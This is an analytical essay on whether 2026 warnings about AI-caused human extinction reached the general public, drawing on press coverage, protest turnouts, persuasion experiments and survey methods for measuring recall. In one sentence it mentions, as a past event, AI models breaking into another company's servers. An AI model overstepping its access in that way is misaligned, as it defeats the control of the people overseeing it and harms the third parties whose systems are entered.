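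Without a count of this kind for autumn 2026, the best evidence is which outlets carried the warning and what they told people. After Coxon's resignation, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the subject as having spread beyond its usual circle. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* criticized similar stories in several outlets that rarely cover AI safety, including Variety. It also reproduced a clip from Fox in which Coxon called AI "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created". He warned on Fox that, unless development slowed, self-improving AI might be able to seize control of the world within a few years. Fox's viewers therefore heard something much closer to the movement's argument than to a complaint about reckless companies.

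The warning also reached local and foreign news. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, covered a protest at Downing Street on 15 September for Westminster Extra, a newspaper in central London. In November, Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, reported in several languages on a later march. The headline of its Albanian report, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, includes "the risk of human extinction", while the headline of its Turkish report, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, mentions only hundreds of activists who wanted tougher rules.

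A list of outlets does not show how often their audiences encountered the subject. A specialist newsletter such as Transformer covers AI risk all year, while a local newspaper generally covers it only when there is a resignation or a protest. Variety's readers may have seen one story in September and nothing since. That still counts as exposure, and those readers are far more likely than Transformer's subscribers to be non-specialists, but a single story is easy to forget.

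### Protests from February to December 2026

PauseAI's British branch has grown since its first protest in 2023. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that only two people attended, including him. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account, its largest protest a year earlier drew fewer than 50 people. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the offices of technology companies in London, according to a press release from PauseAI (2026).

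American protests in the autumn were smaller. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described the San Francisco part of a national walkout on 20 October, and News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covered a college campus that took part.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | King's Cross, London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
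| 17 September | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | OpenAI's office, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 20 October | State University of New York at Purchase | Dozens | News 12 Westchester |
| 21 November | BBC to Downing Street, London | "Hundreds" | Anadolu |
| 21 November | The same march | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December | BBC to Downing Street, London | Hundreds | Mills |

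The group's account estimated that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 710 on 21 November. A turnout of 1,000 would be above the trend, while Anadolu's "hundreds" is consistent with it. One commenter on the account calculated that, at that pace, protests would reach roughly 10,000 people by early 2029.

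The same commenter doubted that there was a steady trend, because turnout had been about the same in November 2023 and May 2024 and surprisingly low in February 2025. The February 2026 figure also included people from Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's existing harms. PauseAI confirms that the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people had come to demand a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes the head of PauseAI's international organisation telling the crowd, "We do not agree on everything", before he listed concerns that ranged from safety to art.

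The November march was PauseAI's own, and the three marchers in Anadolu's Albanian report, aged 24, 33 and 60, all gave extinction as a reason for coming. If most of the crowd came for that reason, the number marching over extinction grew from around 150 to several hundred or more, a faster rise than in the headline figures. Three interviews are too few to establish this, and PauseAI expects many of its supporters to care more about jobs or killer robots. One of the three, Chris, apologised twice for sounding like science fiction. If someone who has joined a march feels the need to apologise, other worried people may well hide their concern from pollsters, as Rethink Priorities suspected.

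Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the December march, with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front. Much of its message was about the energy that data centers use. Adding its turnout to November's would combine at least two causes and count twice anyone who went to both.

In the United States, the October walkout took place in about 50 cities and college campuses. If each drew 25 to 60 people, as the two local reports might suggest, the total was between 1,250 and 3,000, though larger crowds in New York or Los Angeles could push it higher. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. It also quotes Evan Hubinger's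 warning about extinction.

Organisations that represent nurses or fight climate change had put their names to a page that carried the extinction warning, and they can pass it on to members who never followed the debate about AI. That is probably better evidence of reach than the size of any of the crowds, though it doesn't show that those members noticed the warning. The signs KQED described outside OpenAI were about water, data centers and the power of big technology companies.

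### Why a small march shows so little about reach

Turnout at a march gives only a minimum for the number of people who have heard of its cause, because people drop out at every step between hearing a warning and marching. A march of 300 could come from an audience of a thousand or ten million. The invented figures below show how two very different audiences could produce the same crowd.

| Step | Large audience | Small, committed audience |
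|---|---|---|
| Heard the warning | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Believe it | 30%: 3,000,000 | 50%: 50,000 |
| Give it priority | 5%: 150,000 | 20%: 10,000 |
| Find out about the march | 10%: 15,000 | 50%: 5,000 |
| Turn up | 2%: 300 | 6%: 300 |

PauseAI UK's figures show how few of a campaign's supporters can turn up to a march. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. If that means at least 20,000, even a November crowd of 1,000 was at most a twentieth the size of that group, and some of the marchers must have joined earlier. Many of the new supporters presumably lived too far from London or had only wanted to leave an email address. Judging the campaign's support by the crowd in Whitehall would therefore leave out nearly all of them.

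Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI's American organisation, who thinks its protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Others may stay away because they don't want to be seen with radicals. The same article describes a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. PauseAI and another protest group responded by condemning violence.

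Growth in turnout is ambiguous for similar reasons. PauseAI UK finds it easier to get people to sign up for a conference than for a march, so it holds the two close together and invites the conference audience to both. A bigger crowd may only mean that the organisers have become better at bringing people from one to the other. The group leaves most of the persuading of the public to others and expects progress in AI to bring in supporters. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry, and that most people need a moderate amount. If that's right, turnout could grow substantially because people who heard the warning years ago have now seen enough evidence to worry, even if nobody new has heard it.

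A small protest can also reach many people through the press. The Independent, The Wall Street Journal and other outlets covered the February march, so it probably informed many more people than attended. Michaël Trazzi, the video maker, held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, after attending a short PauseAI protest that he found too easy to ignore.

### The comparison with data centers

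Opponents of data centers appear to mobilise people far more easily. According to second-hand figures, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were fighting data centers in 2026, and the number had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town reportedly stopped a project after collecting over 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people at the London march in February.

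But signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. PauseAI UK's sign-ups are a closer comparison, and they reverse the result: they number in the tens of thousands, at least eleven times the petition's 1,800 signatures. That comparison isn't quite fair either, since PauseAI UK recruits across a whole country. In a town of 10,000 people, 1,800 signatures would represent 18 percent of the population if all the signers lived there, while even 50,000 sign-ups would represent less than a tenth of 1 percent of Britain's population.

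The town's residents also had a specific building to oppose and a council that could stop it. Opposition to a local data center had reached at least 71 percent in two national polls, Lichtenberg reports, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. People worried about extinction have no comparable local decision to influence, and in experiments people are less willing to act on that danger than on nearer ones. The gap between the two movements therefore largely reflects which problems people think they can do something about, and is a poor measure of how many have heard that AI might kill everyone.

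Messages to legislators would make a fairer comparison, since writing one takes about the same effort whatever the subject. ControlAI's count of more than 160,000 messages ended in January 2026, long before Coxon resigned. A weekly count from July to November, with the number of first-time senders, would show whether the autumn's news brought in new people or prompted earlier senders to write again.

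## Experiments on people who receive the message

Experiments can show, at least in part, what the warning does to people who hear it, because the researchers decide who receives which message and question people afterwards. Researchers can't learn this from search figures or the crowds at marches, because people who search for "AI extinction" or march about it may have been worried already.

People who notice a message may not be persuaded by it, and those who are persuaded may not act. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 petitions on Change.org and the posts on X that linked to them. The psychologist Stefan Leach and colleagues found that outraged posts spread further but didn't always bring more signatures.

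People who believe AI could cause extinction don't always worry about it, either. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* cites Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of Americans, in which 22 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI in everyday life. More than half of that 22 percent therefore can't have been worrying a lot.

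### Headlines and articles

The largest experiment on belief tested the accusation that the AI safety movement's talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, and others described its present harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but remained just as concerned about immediate harms, which participants in general considered more important.

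The critics' accusation therefore seems to be wrong about individuals. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion needn't be "either-or". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected to Hoes's summary of the study, which called the existential risks "sci-fi doom", but also pointed out that a researcher who uses that phrase is unlikely to have tilted the result in the movement's favour.

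The study doesn't address every version of the accusation. Alex Hanna, for example, criticised how the speakers on Bernie Sanders's panel at the Capitol had used their time. Although viewers can worry about wages and extinction at once, a senator who spends an hour on extinction has less time to discuss wages.

Hoes and Gilardi's method is also close to how most people come across the warning. Few non-specialists will read a book about superintelligence, but many will see a headline. The experiment suggests that even a headline can make some of them more concerned, but it doesn't show how long the concern lasts.

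In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested longer items, giving people a newspaper article or a video about extinction from AI and asking them before and after to name likely causes of human extinction. More people named AI afterward. This is hardly surprising, since the subject was fresh in their minds and they could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. An answer given minutes after an article mostly shows that the person was paying attention. Answers given weeks later would be much better evidence that the warning had a lasting effect.

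### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

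Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent.

The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, by 20 points, because it can only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

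The people who knew least about the argument beforehand changed their minds most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this if the argument itself was persuasive, because it was new only to the people in the first rows. However, the survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might well feel that they hadn't known much before, which would produce some of the same pattern. There was also no comparison group, and people who have listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

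The study is most useful as an illustration of self-selection. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 audience members surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. The talk raised the audience's figure by 3 points, to 96 percent. The 23-point gap between the audience and the voters before the talk was nearly eight times that gain. Part of the gap may be due to the years between the surveys, but much of it must come from who chooses to attend a lecture with that title.

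The Harvard audience's 70 percent estimate of the risk mostly reflects who chose to attend. The audience's median was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in response to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Only 16 of the 89 people had heard little or nothing about the argument, and even they weren't typical of the public, because they had chosen to come.

People selected themselves a second time by filling in the surveys. About 180 people attended and 129 completed the first survey, but 40 of the 129 didn't complete the second. Some may have left early because they were bored or unconvinced. If none of the 40 raised their estimate, the share of people who did falls from 33 percent to 22 percent.

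Kestin and Soares compared each person's answer with their own earlier one, so self-selection distorts the change less than it distorts the level. But it can still affect the change if people who go to hear an argument are more inclined than others to accept it. Hoes and Gilardi largely avoided this problem by randomly assigning the headlines people saw, so those who read about catastrophe hadn't sought it out.

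### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which of AI's harms would get people to act. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who were concerned about AI and the few who took part in any campaign.

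In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, Social Change Lab describes a trial in which participants read about AI's harms and reported how willing they were to act. Of the 11 arguments tested, environmental damage ranked first, job losses much lower and human extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, gives scores for four of the arguments on an index of willingness to act.

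Neither account explains how Social Change Lab calculated the index. The top score of 100 suggests that the Lab set the most effective argument to 100 and measured the others against it. If zero represents people who read no argument, the extinction argument's score of 14 means that it had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental argument. The last column below shows what the scores would then mean if the environmental argument had persuaded an extra 10 people in every 100 to act, a figure invented for illustration.

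| Argument | Score | Extra people willing to act, per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 | 10 |
| Job loss | 58 | 5.8 |
| Relationship harms | 38 | 3.8 |
| Human extinction | 14 | 1.4 |

A score of 14 means that the extinction argument did badly compared with the other arguments. It doesn't measure how many people the argument moved, and it shouldn't be read as 14 percent of readers being willing to act. The index would be the same if the environmental argument had persuaded only 3 people in 100 and the extinction argument 0.4, but all the arguments would then be close to useless.

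Chance also makes the ranking less reliable. If Social Change Lab split the participants evenly among the arguments, about 315 people read each one. For a yes-or-no action that a quarter of people take, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 7 percentage points. The 8.6-point gap between the first and last rows of the example would exceed that margin, but the gap between relationship harms and extinction would not. Measuring willingness on a finer scale would give more precise results, but the top and bottom of such a ranking would still be more reliable than the order in the middle.

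The founder mentions that over a quarter of participants, or at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a promise to act. But the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about water and electricity. Signing is also much easier when a survey puts the petition in front of you. Social Change Lab acknowledged in its funding request that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it.

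According to the founder, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on current harm and on harm to others, especially those they felt responsible for. These findings are weaker than the ranking of arguments because researchers can randomly assign arguments but not emotions. People who get angry about AI may already have been more inclined to sign petitions. Leach's study of Change.org is another reason for caution.

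Transformer reported that, in Social Change Lab's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but the environment ranked highest for willingness to act. People may fear autonomous weapons without knowing what to do about them, whereas they can oppose a data center when it seeks planning permission.

Some of the organisation's funders would welcome the environmental result. In 2026 one of them, the Climate Emergency Fund, redirected over a third of its grantmaking to campaigns about data centers and AI. Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient measure afterwards, but the way the 11 arguments were written could still affect the result, because a dull paragraph about extinction would lose to a lively one about water. An online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, provides some independent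 support for the power of the environmental argument. Negative environmental messages about AI increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

The date of the trial may matter more than the funding. The trial ran in March 2026, when data centers were in the news and before OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. Social Change Lab noticed that participants expressed more anger about child safety in their written answers during the week when the press was heavily covering Grok's fake nude images. If news coverage affects answers that much, extinction would probably have scored higher in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

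### Psychological explanations

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. It argues that extinction messages fail for three psychological reasons, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The first reason comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by playing down or rejecting the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect a phrase like "everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then drive them away. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it", and that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to.

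Hoes and Gilardi's results count against this, because a person who rejects a message shouldn't become more concerned after reading it. At Harvard, too, none of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument lowered their estimate, though they had chosen to attend. The paper's best example also fits the theory poorly. The paper found that the public responded strongly to reports about Adam Raine, whose suicide his family linked to a chatbot, even though those reports were about a death. A defender could reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments at more than a dozen laboratories and failed, although supporters of the theory dispute their analysis.

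The second reason is that people underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to pay one grain for the first square and double the amount for each square after that, without realising that he will run out long before the last. The warning about AI often depends on similar growth, in which systems improve themselves and get better at doing so each time. Someone who can't picture that will find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic. This explanation is plausible, but it applies only to the version of the argument that depends on such growth. People didn't need a feel for exponential growth to understand the incidents of July 2026 or Coxon's statement that his colleagues thought AI could kill everyone.

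The third reason, the self-reference effect, has the best support. People remember information better and care more about it when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a randomised test on 2,004 British adults in which a modest promise, such as shorter waits in the National Health Service, was more persuasive than dramatic visions of AI transforming society. Those visions were meant to be attractive, so fear of death can't explain why they did worse. The self-reference effect is a better explanation because it applies to both hopeful and frightening messages.

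If AI risk seems distant to people, a good writer may be able to make it feel closer. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test of several stories about AI's dangers. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others were real cases from news reports. It described one poisoning rather than extinction, but the result suggests that a story can affect people even if the harm in it hasn't happened.

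Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced the American public and government policy. They say the danger felt real to viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That answers the objection about distance but not the one about death, because viewers were watching people like themselves die.

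### A forced choice between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested their advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find the messages most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages at random and chose the most and least compelling, so each participant saw each message about three times.

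Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, and last existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well but is bad at showing whether any of them work. Respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so some theme must come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to contact their representatives. Respondents also didn't have to sign or send anything. Because each theme has only three messages, one badly chosen message can lower its average considerably. According to the paper, this happened to mental health. Without a very unpopular message about an AI therapist, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages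 as best about as often as worst.

The ranking agrees with Social Change Lab's on extinction but not on jobs, which came first in the American test and scored only 58 in the British one. The environment couldn't have come first in the American test because it wasn't one of the themes. Americans may also worry more about unemployment because they have less protection from it. The most interesting explanation comes from the focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore seem compelling in a survey and still bring few people into a campaign.

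### Extinction warnings in 2026

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* cited three years of prominent warnings without mass mobilisation. It also noted that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Since the paper appeared, Coxon's posts have drawn a vast number of views, and more of the participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys have named AI unprompted.

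The paper's authors expected extinction messages to attract attention before people dismissed them, so the views alone don't refute it. The rise in unprompted answers is harder for them to explain, because people who had pushed the idea out of their minds wouldn't name it when a pollster asked what might end the human race. It now seems unlikely that most people are incapable of engaging with the warning.

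The paper's more modest claim, that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people to act, has held up better. AI came last among the reasons voters gave for their choice in November's midterms, and even the biggest marches about extinction were small. But the reason people don't act may not be psychological, since those worried about extinction have no local decision to fight, unlike opponents of a data center.

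Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction do raise concern. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which opposes the movement and was published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless claims that the extinction message "has largely failed". It cites a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, in which the message scored low on willingness to act, but that is a poor measure of whether people believe a warning. It also warns the industry to expect messages about warfare and the environment instead.

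### Whether to lead with extinction

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a technology founder, accepts that the danger is real but wants campaigners to start with harms that people can see. It adds a reason to those in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which is that stories that move people need someone to rescue, and extinction would leave nobody. Its main historical example is Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram had shown her harmful material. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. The founder argues that rules to protect children from chatbots might similarly require testing and incident reports that would also be useful against more dangerous systems, but admits that this overlap is the least proven part of the argument.

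Other organisations give similar advice for different reasons. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends real examples of harm to communities, because the institute wants the public to see AI as a matter of social justice. Transformer argued that protests against a future superintelligence can rally only a limited number of people, while anger at billionaire executives has much wider appeal. Campaigners who follow this advice may well gain supporters, but those supporters won't necessarily have heard that AI could cause human extinction.

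Andrea Miotti of ControlAI starts from a different problem, which he described to The Philadelphia Inquirer as a "massive awareness gap with the public". If most people have never heard that AI might kill everyone, they won't learn it from a campaign about electricity bills. Such a campaign could even lead to laws that do nothing about the danger, since a town can block a data center without slowing the development of superintelligence. On this view, people first need to know about the danger, so it matters less that messages about extinction score badly on willingness to act.

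The rankings are also based on averages, and a campaign doesn't need to persuade the average person. If a warning about extinction persuaded one person in 100 to write to Parliament and left the rest unmoved, it would do badly in any of these experiments, yet 1 percent of British adults is more than half a million people. ControlAI's 30,000 letter-writers show that such people exist. A movement that needs to win elections has more reason to worry about the people it leaves unmoved.

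Campaigners could try to warn about both immediate harms and existential risk. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on the AI safety movement, told Transformer that the movement might learn from climate campaigners, who had linked immediate problems such as traffic pollution to the long-term danger. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that one worry doesn't drive out the other is encouraging for this approach. But any such campaign could suffer if AI becomes a partisan issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI's economic effects with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, using real petitions on Change.org. They concluded in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise.

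The approach also depends on people moving from worry about children to worry about extinction. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may later become concerned about superintelligence, or may be satisfied once the chatbots have age checks. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people with a message about children and ask them months later what they thought about extinction.

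## Measurements that would show a substantial non-specialist audience

Showing that warnings about AI have reached a substantial non-specialist audience requires counting people instead of views, finding out how many had no earlier interest in the subject, and checking that they remember what they heard. Advertisers and public health researchers have dealt with the same problems for decades, and most of their methods would work here. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is given.

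### Counting each viewer once

Adding two channels' audiences together counts their shared viewers twice, so advertisers subtract the overlap to get the net reach:

Net reach = A + B − both

Suppose 3 million American adults watch channel A, 2 million watch channel B, and 1.5 million of these people watch both. Net reach is 3.5 million, although the two audiences add up to 5 million. With a third channel, the calculation subtracts the overlap between each pair and then adds back the people who watch all three, because the subtractions have removed them completely:

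Net reach = A + B + C − (A and B) − (A and C) − (B and C) + all three

If channel C has 1 million viewers, of whom 800,000 also watch A, 700,000 also watch B and 600,000 watch all three channels, C adds only 100,000 people to the combined audience of A and B, bringing net reach to 3.6 million.

Channel owners already have part of this information. YouTube estimates how many different people watched a channel, counting each person once however many videos they watched or devices they used, according to its *Understand your unique viewers data*. The estimate covers at most 90 days, so AI in Context can't look up how many different people have watched its first video since 2025. Owners can also see which other channels their viewers watch, but they would need to know how many people watch each combination. Google, which owns YouTube, could probably calculate this. Its *Cross-media reach between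 linear TV and digital* describes a report that shows advertisers how much their television and online audiences overlap.

When nobody knows the overlap, analysts often assume that watching one channel makes a person neither more nor less likely to watch another. The marketing news site PPC Land calls this the Sainsbury formula:

Combined share = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a and b are the shares of the population that each channel reaches. In a country of 270 million adults, the formula would predict that about 22,000 people watch both A and B, instead of 1.5 million. It would put the net reach of all three channels at 5.96 million, slightly less than the sum of their separate audiences. Morse and Joglegkar found in *Methods for Cross-Platform Reach that are 40% More Accurate than Random Duplication* that such formulas undercount overlap across television, streaming and online video. The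 formulas would probably undercount it even more for channels about AI risk, if Michaël Trazzi is right that the same people subscribe to all of them.

A survey can avoid the problem by asking each person about every channel. But a channel with 3 million adult viewers reaches about 1 percent of the country, so a survey of 1,220 people would include only about 13 of its viewers. Surveys are good for measuring how many people a warning reached by any route, but platform data is much better for measuring a single channel's audience.

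### Who the viewers are

A large audience could still consist mostly of people who already followed the debate. The simplest check is to divide a group's share of the audience by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the audience as it is in the public.

| Group (invented figures) | Share of viewers | Share of adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard little or nothing of the argument before | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
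| Has no university degree | 45% | 65% | 0.69 |
| Has no technology job | 80% | 94% | 0.85 |

The first row matters most, because many graduates and even programmers have never followed the debate about extinction. If net reach is 3.6 million, the 30 percent who are newcomers number about 1.1 million. The last row is weak evidence of a non-specialist audience, because nearly everyone lacks a technology job. People with technology jobs make up 20 percent of these viewers and 6 percent of adults, so they are more than three times as common in the audience as in the country.

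Kestin and Soares have already written a suitable question for the first row. It asks how much people had heard or read, before the day of the survey, about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. If a pollster asked a random sample of adults this question, other researchers could compare any audience's answers with the public's.

It would be better to ask people how familiar they are with the argument before they hear the warning than afterwards, as was done at Harvard. The Annenberg Public Policy Center kept 93 percent of its spring 2026 sample for the summer. A panel like that could record people's familiarity in one season and ask in the next what they have heard since.

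Asking people how much they know about AI in general would work less well. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to hold views similar to those of people who scored badly on its knowledge test. The test covered some of advocates' favourite facts, which may partly explain the similarity, but the result also suggests that people who claim expertise don't necessarily know the warning.

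Creators could publish more audience data than they do. YouTube shows channel owners their viewers' age and gender, what else those viewers watched in the past week, and how many are new, casual or regular. The "new" group also includes people who deleted their viewing history or hadn't watched the channel for over a year. YouTube doesn't list education, occupation or earlier interest in AI among the data it provides.

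The list of other videos that viewers watched is probably the most useful of these measurements. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that only 4 percent of the traffic to the first video came from outside YouTube, so YouTube has a viewing history for many of the people who watched it. If they mostly watched cookery and football the same week, AI in Context had found a new audience, but if they mostly watched other videos about AI, most of its millions of views came from people already interested in the subject.

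### Whether people remember the warning

People often say they have heard of things that never happened. A survey can measure this by asking about a real event and an invented one. Let *r* be the share who really remember the event, and *f* the share who claim to remember the invented one. If people who don't remember the real event claim to at the same rate, then:

Share who say yes = r + (1 − r) × f

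Solving this for *r* gives the corrected figure:

r = (share who say yes − f) ÷ (1 − f)

If 40 percent say they heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation and 10 percent say they heard about an invented resignation, the corrected figure is (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 33 percent.

The correction for false recall can be much larger. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, asked Americans about false headlines that had circulated before the vote and others that the researchers had invented. About 15 percent recalled the circulated headlines and 14 percent recalled the invented ones, so almost none of the reported recall reflected real memory. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *Assessing misinformation recall and accuracy perceptions*, used the same method with 1,045 adults early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, 37 percent recalled prominent false claims about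 the virus's origins and the government's response, but subtracting false recall lowered that to about 11 percent. For claims about fake treatments, the same correction lowered recall from 30 percent to about 3 percent.

Both studies subtracted one percentage from the other, which would give 30 percent in the Coxon example. That is slightly too low, because someone who really remembers an event can't also falsely claim to remember it. The 11 percent that Kreps and Kriner found would be about 15 percent under the formula above.

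Some false claims come from people who aren't trying to answer truthfully. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 adults who had signed up to take surveys online. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Many of these people would presumably say they had heard of Coxon too. Removing everyone who failed such a trap question cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions from 7 to 1 percent. Keeping only people Pew could find in a voter file instead raised that share to 12 percent, because many honest respondents had refused to give their names. Polls that recruit people offline by random sampling largely avoid bogus respondents, so a small random sample may be more informative than a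 large, cheap opt-in sample.

The result also depends on the invented event. Singh and Churchill, in *Using the Theory of Signal Detection to Improve Ad Recognition Testing*, warned in 1986 that the choice of fake advertisement could change a score, and that some corrected scores came out below zero. If 40 percent recall the real event, the corrected figure is 37 percent when 5 percent claim to recall the invented one, and 25 percent when 20 percent do. An invented resignation from an AI company is particularly tricky because several researchers have resigned, and someone who remembers Coxon's warning but not his name may claim to recall the invented resignation. The correction would then remove people the warning had reached. A pollster should use two or three invented events and report the range.

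Singh and Churchill recommended a different measure, d′ ("d-prime"), for separating memory from a general readiness to say yes. It converts both percentages into positions on a normal curve, written *z*, and takes the difference:

d′ = z(real event) − z(invented event)

| Group (invented figures) | Recall the real event | Recall the invented event | Corrected recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 40% | 10% | 33% | 1.03 |
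| Younger adults | 60% | 25% | 47% | 0.93 |

Many more young people remember the event according to the simple correction, but according to d′ they are slightly worse at telling real events from invented ones, and may only be quicker to say yes. The simple correction is still better for measuring reach because it gives a share of people, which d′ doesn't. But before claiming that the warning reached one group more than another, a pollster should check that both measures show the difference.

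The wording of survey questions also matters. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm*, a review, describes a study in which 39 percent of people who had not been exposed to a campaign said they had seen its advertisements. In another study, which asked people to recall a campaign without prompting, only 9 percent of the unexposed group said so. Prompts help people who have half forgotten a campaign, but they also produce more false claims. *The Validity of Impressions as a Media Dose Metric*, a study of anti-smoking advertising in California, used both approaches. Its survey asked people whether they had recently seen or heard any of the state's advertisements and also played them the videos.

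For AI, a pollster could show a clip of Coxon on Fox and ask what he was warning about. Someone who recognises him but answers "jobs" has come across the story but not taken in the claim about extinction. The survey should also ask whether people have heard anyone warn that AI could cause human extinction, since many may have heard it from someone else, such as Geoffrey Hinton or a friend. The decoy for that question would be an invented expert warning, such as that undersea cables are heating the oceans.

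### Where they heard it

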